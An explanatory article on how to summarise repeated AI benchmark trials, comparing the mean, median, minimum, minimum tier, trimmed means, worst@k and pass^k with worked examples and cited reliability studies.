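# Mean, median, minimum or minimum tier: summarising repeated benchmark trials under different risk tolerances

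## Repeated trials and four ways to summarise them

A benchmark is a fixed set of items (questions, tasks or scenarios) that evaluators use to measure what an AI system can do or how safely it behaves. A trial is one complete run of a system on a single item or on the whole benchmark. The same system often scores differently on the same test from one trial to the next, so evaluators who run several trials get a list of scores. Readers of a leaderboard or safety report usually want one result, so evaluators use an aggregation rule to reduce the list to one.

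Evaluators usually summarise repeated trials with the mean, but they can also use the median, the minimum or the minimum tier. The choice can change which system ranks first, and it determines whether one disastrous trial in ten affects the published figure. Higher scores are better by convention, so evaluators first reverse any raw score that counts something bad, such as harmful answers. Otherwise the minimum would be the score of the best trial.

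### Why the same system scores differently

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often this is not the most likely token. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single different draw near the start can lead to a different answer.

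Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much repeated runs vary. They tested three models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, using two scaffolds (the software that supplies a model with tools and runs it in a loop) and two temperature settings, and ran each configuration ten times. Two runs of the same task often began to differ within the first few percent of their tokens. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of a configuration's ten runs.

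Scores still vary between runs at temperature zero, even though the software always takes the most likely token. When Bjarnason and colleagues set the temperature to zero, the standard deviation of one model's score rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of instability in reasoning tests, also found that variation between runs persisted at zero.

Part of the remainder comes from arithmetic. A processor rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks higher. The order depends on the batch size, the number of requests that the processor handles together. Simon Willison reported in September 2025 that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab had identified changes in batch size, which varies with the load on the server, as the main reason identical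 requests to a hosted model get different outputs.

The effect can be large on a short test. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, even without random sampling. Models that reason at length seem to be affected most. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 8.39 points for a reasoning version of Llama and 1.92 points for an ordinary Llama model of the same size, using four processors and a common 16-bit number format.

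Agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, also depend on a changing environment. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six limits on computing resources. The most generous setup scored 6 percentage points higher than the strictest. Each setup's limit stays constant, so running more trials on one setup will not average out its effect. Network traffic and outages do vary between trials, and Anthropic's engineers noticed pass rates drifting with the time of day, though they did not measure the drift. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of agent configurations finished a task in some runs but not others, and this share ranged from 18% to 72% depending on the task.

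Many benchmarks vary less than this between runs. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents Arabic-centric models, ran each model three times on each benchmark and found that almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point. The exceptions were mostly small benchmarks, including one with 100 questions where the standard deviation reached 4.2 points. Modest variation can still change the order of models with similar scores. *Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models three times each on 105 mathematics problems. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the ranking from a single run reversed at least one pair of models compared with the ranking from all three runs. However, none of the verdicts on statistical significance changed, which suggests that the reversals were mostly among models of similar strength.

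### Four rules applied to three systems

Suppose that three systems each take the same test ten times, with scores from 0 to 100.

| System | Scores in ten trials |
| --- | --- |
| A | 92, 91, 93, 90, 92, 94, 91, 93, 12, 12 |
| B | 80, 81, 79, 82, 80, 78, 81, 80, 79, 80 |
| C | 71, 95, 96, 94, 95, 97, 96, 95, 94, 97 |

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of scores. The median is the middle score when the scores are sorted, or the average of the two middle scores if the number of trials is even. The minimum is the lowest score. The minimum tier is the lowest tier that any trial falls into, after the evaluator has divided the scale into ordered tiers. The tiers here are Critical (below 40), Weak (40 to 69), Acceptable (70 to 84) and Good (85 and above).

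| Rule | A | B | C | Order, best first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 76 | 80 | 93 | C, B, A |
| Median | 91.5 | 80 | 95 | C, A, B |
| Minimum | 12 | 78 | 71 | B, C, A |
| Minimum tier | Critical | Acceptable | Acceptable | B and C level, then A |

Each of the four rules ranks the systems in a different order. System A averages 92 in eight of its trials but scores only 12 in the other two. Those failures lower its mean by 16 points to 76, which is nowhere near any score A produced. The median doesn't depend on how bad the failures were, and would still be 91.5 if the two 12s were 0s or 89s. B ranks last under the median but first under the minimum because its scores all fall between 78 and 82. C is excellent in nine of its ten trials, but its one score of 71 puts it 7 points behind B on the minimum. B and C tie on the minimum tier because 71 and 78 both count as Acceptable.

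In this example, the minimum tier is the tier of the lowest score, because each tier is a range of scores. Evaluators can also assign tiers directly to outcomes, for instance by the severity of an agent's mistake, without first giving them numeric scores.

Score bands can also be used to check whether trials agree. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times, sorts the scores into pass, partial and fail, and flags the task if the scores fall in more than one band. With the four tiers above, a similar check would flag A and C but not B. It would not distinguish A, whose worst trial was a disaster, from C, whose worst trial was acceptable, because it measures whether trials agree rather than how bad the worst one was.

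The ranking of real systems can also depend on which summary is used. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on five data-extraction tasks, ten times per task, with a different random seed for the simulated faults each time. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 had a mean of 0.930 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a mean of 0.924, practically a tie. GPT-5's lowest score was 0.00, while Claude Haiku's was 0.787.

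A third model, GPT-4o, behaved much like System A, scoring either 1 or 0 on one task. Zhang and colleagues repeated that task 30 times to find out why. In all 14 successful runs the model at some point varied a faulty page request, and in the 16 failures it never did. The researchers could identify a cause for these zeros, so dismissing them as noise would have been a mistake.

### The order of aggregation

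The three-system example has one score per trial. A benchmark with many items has one score per item per trial, so evaluators have to decide whether to combine scores across items or across trials first. Suppose a system attempts two items in two trials, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. It scores (1, 0) on the first item and (0, 1) on the second, so it solves one item in each trial. Averaging across items first gives 0.5 for each trial, and the minimum of those averages is 0.5. Taking each item's minimum across trials first gives 0 for both items, because the system fails each item once, and the average of those minima is 0.

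The lowest run average is always at least as high as the average of the item minima. In any run, each item's score is at least as high as that item's minimum over all runs, so the run's average is at least as high as the average of those minima. The lowest run average equals the average of the item minima only if a single run is the worst, or tied for the worst, on every item.

On a large benchmark the difference can be large, because different items fail in different runs and the failures average out within each run. DeepSWE-preview, one of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. Its lowest run average out of ten was close to that, at 31.6%, but the estimated share of tasks that it would solve in all of five attempts was only 15.5%. Someone who wants to know how low the next leaderboard score might fall needs the lowest run average, while the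 15.5% is more informative for someone who will give the agent the same kind of task every day.

The mean avoids this problem as long as every item has the same number of trials, but the median does not. LatticeFlow's *Per-sample Trials*, a page from the manual of a commercial evaluation tool, works through an example in which a model faces three prompts five times each, scoring 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The scores are (1, 1, 0, 1, 1) for the first prompt, (0, 1, 1, 1, 0) for the second and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) for the third. The manual takes the mean for each prompt and arrives at an overall score of 0.80. Applying the other rules to the same scores, with refusal as the desired behaviour, gives the following results.

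| Order | Mean | Median | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apply the rule to each item's trials, then average the items | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Average the items in each run, then apply the rule to the runs | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The median of the same fifteen observations can thus suggest that the model is flawless or that it complies with a third of the prompts. Tiers raise the same issue. One Critical outcome among hundreds of good ones sets the result if the evaluator assigns a tier to each item's outcome, but it hardly moves the run average and may never show up if the evaluator assigns tiers to run averages instead.

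Evaluation software often sets the order by default. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, first combines the trials of each item and then computes a metric over the items, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*. By default, it combines trials by taking their mean. The built-in alternatives include the median and the maximum but not the minimum, though for scores of 0 and 1 an evaluator can get the same result as a minimum by requiring success in every trial. LatticeFlow offers a minimum both over the trials of an item and over all the items, so "min" in a configuration file may refer to either.

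### Trials, items and hazard categories

Scores can also vary across groups of items. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) distinguishes the single attempt, the task, and the scenario the task belongs to, such as retail or healthcare. Averaging at each higher level hides variation at the level below. In one of the paper's examples, an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on a task that makes up three quarters of the workload and 0.8 on the task that makes up the rest. The overall success rate is 0.35, which matches neither task's rate.

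In safety testing, the groups are often hazard categories, which sort items by the kind of harm they test for. Imagine a benchmark with 90 items on fraud, where a system responds safely 95% of the time, and 10 items on self-harm, where it does so 20% of the time. The safe rate is 87.5% over all items, the average of the two categories is 57.5%, and the lowest category is 20%. For grouped items, Inspect reports the overall figure across all items by default, but the evaluator can choose the average of the groups instead. None of these numbers measures variation between trials. If the system failed the same eight self-harm items every time, its minimum over trials in that category would equal its mean.

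Published "worst-case" scores mix these levels, so two of them are comparable only if the lowest value ranges over the same thing:

- *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) takes the lowest of k answers to each of 60 clinical cases and averages over the cases. This is worst@k, a minimum over trials followed by a mean over items.
- "Worst-of-k" in *CARM* (2026), a paper on training language models, asks whether all k answers to a problem are correct, which makes it a form of pass^k. The paper warns against reading it as robustness to adversarial or unfamiliar inputs. The lowest of several attempts at ordinary questions is a different thing from performance on the worst questions an attacker could devise.
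- Zhang and colleagues take a single minimum over tasks and seeds together, so one bad run on one task fixes the result for the whole benchmark.
- In Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, a model passes a pair of contrasting items only if it handles both correctly. That is a minimum over items, with one trial of each. Three models fully succeeded at 36 of 54 individual items but passed only 12 of the 24 pairs that counted.
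- The "minimum performance" of a prompt in *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, is the lowest score that any model obtains with that prompt. It measures the prompt, and a low value may only mean that one of the models was weak.

Some leaderboards report the worst score alongside the average. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, has columns headed "Avg 3-Run" and "Worst 3-Run" for its grammar task. The second heading makes clear that the worst is taken over runs, which is unclear for many published scores. But the heading alone doesn't specify whether "worst" means the lowest-scoring whole run or the worst answer to each item, which give 0.5 and 0 in the two-item example.

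## The mean and the median

### What the mean estimates

The mean of several trials estimates the expected score of another trial run under the same conditions. Changing one of n scores changes the mean by 1/n as much. Adding a trial moves the mean by the difference between the new score and the old mean, divided by the new number of trials. In the three-system example, the first of System A's two scores of 12 is 80 points below the average of its eight good trials, so it lowers the mean by 80/9, or about 8.9 points. The second lowers it by another 7.1 points.

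Of the four rules, only the mean lets a reader calculate a total. Suppose an agent uses 2,000 tokens in nine runs out of ten and 80,000 in the tenth. The median is 2,000 tokens and the mean is 9,800. An operator who plans a thousand runs should expect to use about 9.8 million tokens, because the total includes the long runs. The same reasoning applies to minutes of staff time saved, or to small refunds that an agent pays in error. In these cases losses add up and good results offset bad ones, so the mean is the right summary even when no single trial is close to it.

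The offsetting becomes a problem when failures are rare and severe. Suppose one system scores 95 in every one of 1,000 trials. Another scores 95.2 in 999 trials but deletes a customer's database in the other and scores 0. Its mean is 95.1, so it ranks first. This is partly because most scales have a floor, so a deleted database can score the same 0 as a correct answer in the wrong format. An evaluator could allow negative scores, and a score below about −105 for the deletion would put the first system ahead. But choosing that score means deciding how many good trials make up for one deletion. By definition, no number of good results makes up for a catastrophic failure, so no finite penalty is large enough.

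### Failing at random and failing the same tasks

The mean also doesn't show how failures are spread over tasks. An agent with a 60% success rate on ten tasks might solve six every time and never solve the other four, or it might solve each task in 60% of its attempts. Users of the first agent can learn which tasks not to give it, and its developers know where to look for the fault. With the second agent, success on one attempt is weak evidence that it will solve the same task again.

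Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study from Princeton University, proposed a measure that separates the two. They call it outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

T is the number of tasks, pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on task t, and the sum runs over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass/fail outcome, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)².

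In one of the study's examples, an airline agent receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. If approval is correct, p is 0.6 and the task's consistency is (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. Four successes out of five would give 0.36. Five out of five would give 1, and so would none out of five, because the formula gives the same score for failing every time as for succeeding every time. An agent that always solves the same six of ten tasks and one that solves every task in three runs out of five both have a mean of 0.6, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.04.

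The formula overstates the consistency of erratic agents when there are few runs, and five is few for this purpose. An agent that passes each run with probability one half would average 0.2 over many tasks, although its true consistency is 0. An earlier preprint of the study also misstated the calculation, so anyone who reuses the metric should take the formula from the later conference version.

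The mean does limit how inconsistent an agent can be. The average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so an agent with overall success rate a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². At a 60% success rate, consistency can be almost anywhere between 0.04 and 1, but at 95% it is at least 0.81. This is relevant to an objection Rabanser and colleagues discuss, that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They accept this for a perfectly accurate agent, but reply that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

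### Reliability and accuracy in 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer-service conversations in which the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

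Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed that setting. In further runs the researchers paraphrased the instructions, made tools fail with probability 0.2, and changed the format of the tools' inputs and outputs. From all this they computed twelve metrics in four groups:

- consistency between identical runs, in outcomes, actions and costs;
- robustness to paraphrases, faults and changes of format;
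- predictability, meaning how well an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success;
- safety, meaning how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe the violations are.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low across all the models, and smaller models often matched or exceeded larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore more ways to vary. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

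The overall reliability score is itself an average of the first three groups, so it can hide differences between metrics. Most models already scored close to the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and success rate, improved noticeably in recent models. The nearly flat overall score therefore combines metrics that improved, metrics that had little room to improve and metrics that stayed low. The finding of low consistency is more solid, but the study covers only two benchmarks with one scaffold each. The researchers also note that running agents at temperature zero may make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise their accuracy.

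Inconsistency matters less when someone checks the work. A programmer who reviews each suggestion from a coding assistant can reject the bad ones, so an occasional failure wastes a little time. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with 90% success and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

They kept safety out of the overall average because they consider violations "inherently a tail phenomenon", in which an agent may behave safely 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm the other 1%. For example, a hypothetical agent that scores 0.7 for consistency, 0.9 for robustness and 0.8 for predictability has an overall score of 0.80. Adding a safety score of 0.99 would raise it to about 0.85, even though the agent causes a catastrophe once in every hundred tasks.

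The separate safety score still has part of this problem. It equals 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, and that product is the mean severity over all tasks. The study weights low, medium and high severity at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so an agent with a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, as does an agent with a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks. Only the study's separate figures for frequency and severity distinguish the two agents. Rabanser and colleagues propose treating any deterioration in the safety metrics as a hard constraint rather than trading it against other scores.

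### The median and its breakdown point

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of observations that can move its result arbitrarily far when replaced with arbitrarily extreme values. One observation is enough to do this to the mean, so its breakdown point falls towards zero as the number of trials grows. The median's breakdown point is about one half, and no sensible measure of the centre can do better, because beyond that point the extreme values are the majority. The median stays within the range of the remaining scores even if four of ten trials, or five of eleven, are arbitrarily bad.

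The usual argument for the median is that a few extreme values can make the mean useless. NIST, the US standards institute, illustrates this in its statistics handbook with 10,000 random numbers from a Cauchy distribution, which is symmetric but produces occasional enormous values. The numbers ranged from about −29,000 to 89,000. Their median was −0.016, close to the centre at zero, but the mean was 3.70, well above the vast majority of the numbers.

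This argument is weaker for benchmark scores, because most of them have a fixed range. On a scale from 0 to 100, one trial in ten can move the mean by at most 10 points. The argument applies better to running times and costs, which have no upper limit. However, an operator paying for the tokens still needs the mean.

The median offers this protection but is less precise than the mean when scores follow a normal distribution (the symmetric bell curve). Both then estimate the same value, but in large samples the median's variance is π/2, or about 1.57, times that of the mean. This gives the median an efficiency of about 64%, meaning that the median of 100 trials is roughly as precise as the mean of 64.

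When scores are skewed, the mean and the median estimate different values, and running more trials will not make them agree. NIST's sample from an exponential distribution, which has a long tail of high values, has a mean of 1.001 and a median of 0.684. According to NIST, it is not obvious which is the more meaningful typical value for such data. Scores from repeated trials of an AI system are often skewed in the other direction, with many good scores and a few very bad ones. The median is then higher than the mean, as it is for System A.

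With pass/fail outcomes, the median becomes a majority vote. It is 1 if the system passes more than half of its trials, 0 if it fails more than half, and 0.5 if there is an exact tie. The airline agent that denies two refunds out of five gets a perfect median, the same as an agent that approves all five. A system that fails catastrophically in 40% of its trials can keep a perfect median however many trials the evaluator runs, and more trials would only make the evaluator more confident in that score.

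Taking the median for each item can also produce a benchmark score higher than the expected score of a single run. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of solving each item, independently in each trial. It will pass at least three of five trials on about 68% of the items, so the average of the item medians will be about 0.68, while a user who asks once gets a correct answer 60% of the time. With more trials per item, the average approaches 1. This score can describe a product that generates several answers and returns the most common one, but it is misleading for a product that answers once.

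The median can also hide occasional successes. If an evaluator tests whether a model can carry out a dangerous task, and the model succeeds in 8 of 20 attempts, the median attempt is a failure. A report that gave only the median would suggest that the model can't do the task.

### Trimmed and interquartile means

A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. The evaluator sorts the scores, drops a fixed share from each end and averages the rest. The result is the ordinary mean if nothing is trimmed and the median if nearly everything is. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters, so its breakdown point is 25%.

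The following table applies the three rules to 20 trials in which each success scores 100 and each failure scores 0. The interquartile mean drops the five lowest and five highest scores and averages the other ten.

| Failures in 20 trials | Mean | Interquartile mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 60 | 70 | 100 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
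| 12 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 15 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The mean falls by 5 points with each failure. The interquartile mean stays at 100 until failures make up more than a quarter of the trials, then falls twice as fast as the mean. The median stays at 100 until failures reach half of the trials, then drops sharply. A system that fails one time in five therefore scores 100 under both robust rules.

Statisticians like trimmed means because they give up less precision than the median. In *Descriptive Statistics for Nonparametric Models II. Location* (1975), Bickel and Lehmann compared three broad classes of measures of the centre. They found that only trimmed means and certain other weighted quantiles were both robust and guaranteed to have high efficiency relative to the mean, whatever the underlying distribution.

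In AI research, trimmed means are particularly common in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Researchers compare algorithms across a suite of tasks, such as video games, and often train each algorithm only a few times per task because training takes a lot of compute. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) criticised the field's habit of reporting only a mean or median over tasks. A few tasks with outlying scores can dominate the mean, and an algorithm can score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing its median. They recommended the interquartile mean with a confidence interval, and showed that the ranking of algorithms can depend on the metric.

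Researchers still follow this practice, but they trim different things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests agents on modified versions of games, pools the scores of all runs on all games before trimming them. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes one final score for each training run and trims the best and worst quarter of the runs. The choice matters for an agent that always fails the same one game in five. Pooling all the scores puts those failures in the lowest quarter, which is removed, while trimming each game's runs separately keeps the failed games in the result.

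Discarding bad runs is more defensible in reinforcement learning than in the evaluation of a finished system, because a reinforcement learning run is usually a whole training process. A researcher who trains ten agents can discard the one that learned nothing and deploy a good one, so users need not encounter the failure. A trial of a finished system represents one use of it, so if a quarter of the trials go badly, we can expect about a quarter of uses to go badly too.

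Trimming across datasets raises a similar concern. *Ranking Models Across a Benchmark*, a tutorial for the benchmarking package evaluma, constructs five artificial models with scores from 0 to 1 on eight datasets. Model B scores about 0.15 on three datasets and about 0.82 on the other five, while Model C scores about 0.71 on all eight.

| Model | Mean (rank) | 25% trimmed mean (rank) | Median (rank) |
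| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.618 (2) | 0.552 (5) | 0.429 (5) |
| B | 0.567 (5) | 0.645 (2) | 0.807 (1) |
| C | 0.715 (1) | 0.714 (1) | 0.713 (2) |
| D | 0.597 (3) | 0.598 (3) | 0.599 (3) |
| E | 0.595 (4) | 0.597 (4) | 0.598 (4) |

Model B ranks last by the mean but first by the median. The tutorial treats B's three weak datasets as outliers that hide its typical performance, which is reasonable if the user wants to know how B will do on most datasets. But if the eight datasets were hazard categories in a safety test, B would have the best median while failing badly in three of them. The trimmed mean partly reflects these failures only because it drops two scores at each end, which leaves one of B's three low scores in the average.

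The effect can be milder on real data. The tutorial also ranks image models on 19 geospatial datasets, where switching from the mean to the interquartile mean left the top two models in place and moved the sixth and seventh up to third and fourth.

### Faulty measurements and bad behaviour

Before using a robust rule, an evaluator should check whether the outliers come from faults in the measurement or from the system's behaviour. If a network failure interrupted a trial, its score of 0 is not evidence about the system. But a 0 can also result from the system deleting a file, which is the kind of behaviour the test was meant to detect.

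Engineers have long made a similar distinction. Under ASTM's *Standard Practice for Dealing With Outlying Observations* (2021), which covers repeated measurements, experimenters discard a value if they know something went wrong with the procedure, even when the value agrees with the rest of the data. If the value is only an extreme case of the variability in the data, they keep it. They set aside outliers of special interest for closer study, since these may point to a root cause. If they find nothing abnormal, they report the outlying values and explain how far they used them in the analysis.

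Trimming and the median use only the rank of each score, so they can't distinguish faulty measurements from genuine results. They discount a genuine disaster at the bottom of the list and keep a faulty measurement that falls in the middle. An evaluator who knows that certain trials were faulty should remove or repeat them, whatever they scored, and then choose an aggregation rule for the rest.

Statistical tests for outliers do not settle the question either. ASTM's basic test for a single low value divides the distance from the mean to the lowest score by the standard deviation. For System A the result is 1.90, below the 5% threshold of 2.18 for ten observations, so the test would not flag either score of 12. If System A had failed only once, in nine trials, the result would be 2.66, well above the threshold of 2.11. The second score of 12 inflates the standard deviation enough that the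 test flags neither, an effect known as masking. ASTM recommends other tests when there may be several outliers, but even a test that flagged both scores would show only that they are unusual, not why.

Robust rules are most useful when faults are plausible, occasional and hard to trace, for example when many agents share an unreliable network and the logs are incomplete. Even then, a median over trials helps only if the fault affects a minority of them. A wrong answer key affects every trial of an item, so the median for that item is also wrong. Rabanser and colleagues had to drop the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks because taking the median of five runs of each task would have left the errors in place.

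### The highest median and the worst failure

*Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 31 prompts about the Saudi dialect of Arabic and the culture around it. Native speakers wrote the prompts and listed the points a good answer should contain. Human graders awarded marks for those points and deducted marks for errors the model introduced, such as an invented origin for a phrase. The deductions could exceed the marks awarded, so a misleading answer could score below zero and lower the mean more than a blank one would.

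| Model | Mean | Median | Lowest score | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 53.1 | 58.3 | −21.2 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 52.6 | 61.5 | −44.8 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 | 50.7 | 54.2 | −6.2 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7 | 55.2 | −24.2 | 29.2 |

GPT-5.6 had the highest median and the worst single answer. Gemini 3.7 had the lowest median, but its worst answer was much less bad than any other model's. Every model's median is higher than its mean because each model gave a few very poor answers. The difference is largest for Claude Opus 5, at 12.5 points. Its four negative scores put it last on the mean but not on the median. The top three means are too close, given the spread of the scores, to rank those models.

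The low scores appear to reflect how the models behaved, since the graders had to justify each deduction by pointing to something in the answer. Trimming these scores would therefore discard what a cautious buyer most needs to know. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues similarly suggest that users who can't tolerate occasional severe failures may prefer a model with a narrower spread, even if its mean is lower.

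However, this spread is across prompts rather than trials, because the researchers took only the first response to each prompt. GPT-5.6 got its −44.8 on a prompt about a traditional kind of footwear, for which Kimi K3 scored 62 and Gemini 3.7 scored 55. GPT-5.6 may lack the relevant knowledge and fail this prompt every time, or it may usually answer well and have produced one bad response. Finding out would require repeated trials of the same prompt.

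## The minimum over repeated trials

The lowest score over repeated trials of a prompt depends on both the system and the number of trials, because each additional trial can lower the minimum but cannot raise it. Minima from different numbers of trials are therefore not comparable, and a minimum published without its number of trials is hard to interpret.

### How the minimum falls with more trials

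The lowest of k scores is above some value x only if all k scores are above x. If the trials are independent, the probability of this is P(score > x)ᵏ. On a scale from 0 to 100, the expected minimum is

E[minimum of k trials] = ∫₀¹⁰⁰ P(score > x)ᵏ dx

With k = 1 this is the mean. A larger k shrinks every probability between 0 and 1, so the expected minimum falls unless the system gets the same score every time.

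For normally distributed scores, the drop measured in standard deviations depends only on the number of trials. The last two columns of the table apply this to two systems, each with a standard deviation of 5.

| Trials | Standard deviations below the mean | Expected minimum, mean 80 | Expected minimum, mean 84 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 80.0 | 84.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 77.2 | 81.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 74.2 | 78.2 |
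| 10 | 1.54 | 72.3 | 76.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 70.7 | 74.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 67.5 | 71.5 |

If one lab runs the weaker system 5 times and another runs the stronger one 100 times, the expected minimum is 74.2 for the weaker system and 71.5 for the stronger one, so the stronger system looks almost 3 points worse even though it is 4 points better. A developer could also raise a reported minimum by running fewer trials.

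These multiples hold only for normal scores. System A from the earlier example has a standard deviation of about 34 because of its two scores of 12, and the normal formula would give an expected minimum of about −9 over 100 trials, below the bottom of the scale. If A scores 12 in a fifth of its trials, the chance of at least one 12 is 67% in five trials and 89% in ten. After that, more trials hardly change the minimum. How fast the minimum falls with more trials depends on the shape of the lower tail, so no general correction can convert a five-trial minimum into a ten-trial one.

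### Worst@k

The remedy is to fix k in advance and report it. Worst@k is the expected lowest score among k trials of an item, averaged over items. An evaluator with n ≥ k trials of an item can estimate its expected lowest score by averaging the minimum over every possible set of k trials.

The evaluator doesn't have to go through the sets one by one. Sort the scores from the lowest, s₁, to the highest, sₙ. The score sᵢ is the minimum of a set when the other k − 1 members all come from the n − i scores ranked above it. This gives

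worst@k = Σ sᵢ × C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. For ten trials and k = 5, the lowest score gets a weight of 126/252, the next lowest 70/252 and the third 35/252. The four highest scores get no weight, because at most three scores rank above any of them.

Here is the result for the three systems in the earlier example, each with ten trials.

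| k | System A | System B | System C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 76.0 | 80.0 | 93.0 |
| 3 | 48.8 | 79.0 | 87.4 |
| 5 | 29.4 | 78.6 | 82.6 |
| 7 | 17.2 | 78.3 | 77.9 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 78.0 | 71.0 |

The first row is the mean and the last is the observed minimum, so worst@k covers the range between them. System C leads up to k = 6 because most small sets miss its single score of 71, and System B leads from k = 7. An evaluator who chose k after seeing these scores could therefore decide which system wins, so it makes more sense to base k on the intended use. For example, someone who will run the same report every working day for two weeks and needs all ten to be sound would use k = 10.

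Worst@k also lets the two labs compare their results, because the lab with 100 trials can compute worst@5 and compare it with the other lab's minimum of five. The lab with five trials can't estimate worst@10 without an assumption about the tail, since five trials contain no set of ten. When k equals n, there is only one set per item, so the estimate for each item is a single observed score.

*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* uses worst@k in CSEDB, a test of clinical advice, and credits the measure to OpenAI's HealthBench. The full benchmark has 2,069 questions in 26 medical specialties, with 30 criteria such as spotting a critical illness or avoiding a dangerous drug combination. To test repeatability, the researchers drew 60 cases, two per criterion, and had six models answer each case ten times at a temperature of 1. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 and computed worst@k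 for k from 1 to 10.

Every model's worst@k score fell sharply as k grew. MedGPT, a specialised medical model, scored highest throughout but lost about a third of its score by k = 10. DeepSeek-R1 scored roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for k up to 3 and about 0.4 at k = 10, while OpenAI's o3 was already near 0.4 at k = 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B each lost two thirds of their scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended below 0.1, but this is weak evidence about its consistency because it had averaged below 0.4 on each of the 30 criteria in the main test.

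The ranking is less trustworthy than the general decline, because nine of the study's authors work for Medlinker, which makes MedGPT, and DeepSeek-R1 graded all the answers, including its own. On 411 oncology criteria, DeepSeek-R1's judgements agreed with those of physicians slightly less than the physicians agreed with each other (0.601 against 0.625, where 1 is perfect agreement). Taking the lowest of ten grades also tends to select any answer that the grader marked down by mistake. The models date from the first half of 2025, so the figures don't indicate what current models would score.

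### Pass^k as the minimum of pass/fail outcomes

Some CSEDB criteria are pass/fail. For example, an answer that recommends codeine for a child gets 0, and a safe answer gets 1. For these criteria, the minimum of k trials is 1 if all k succeed and 0 otherwise. If each trial of a task succeeds independently with probability p, the expected minimum is pᵏ. Averaging this over tasks gives pass^k, which is therefore worst@k for pass/fail outcomes.

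Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues later used. Pass^k measures how reliably an agent repeats a success. Its counterpart is the older pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k is the expected maximum, and it is the more cautious figure when success would be dangerous.

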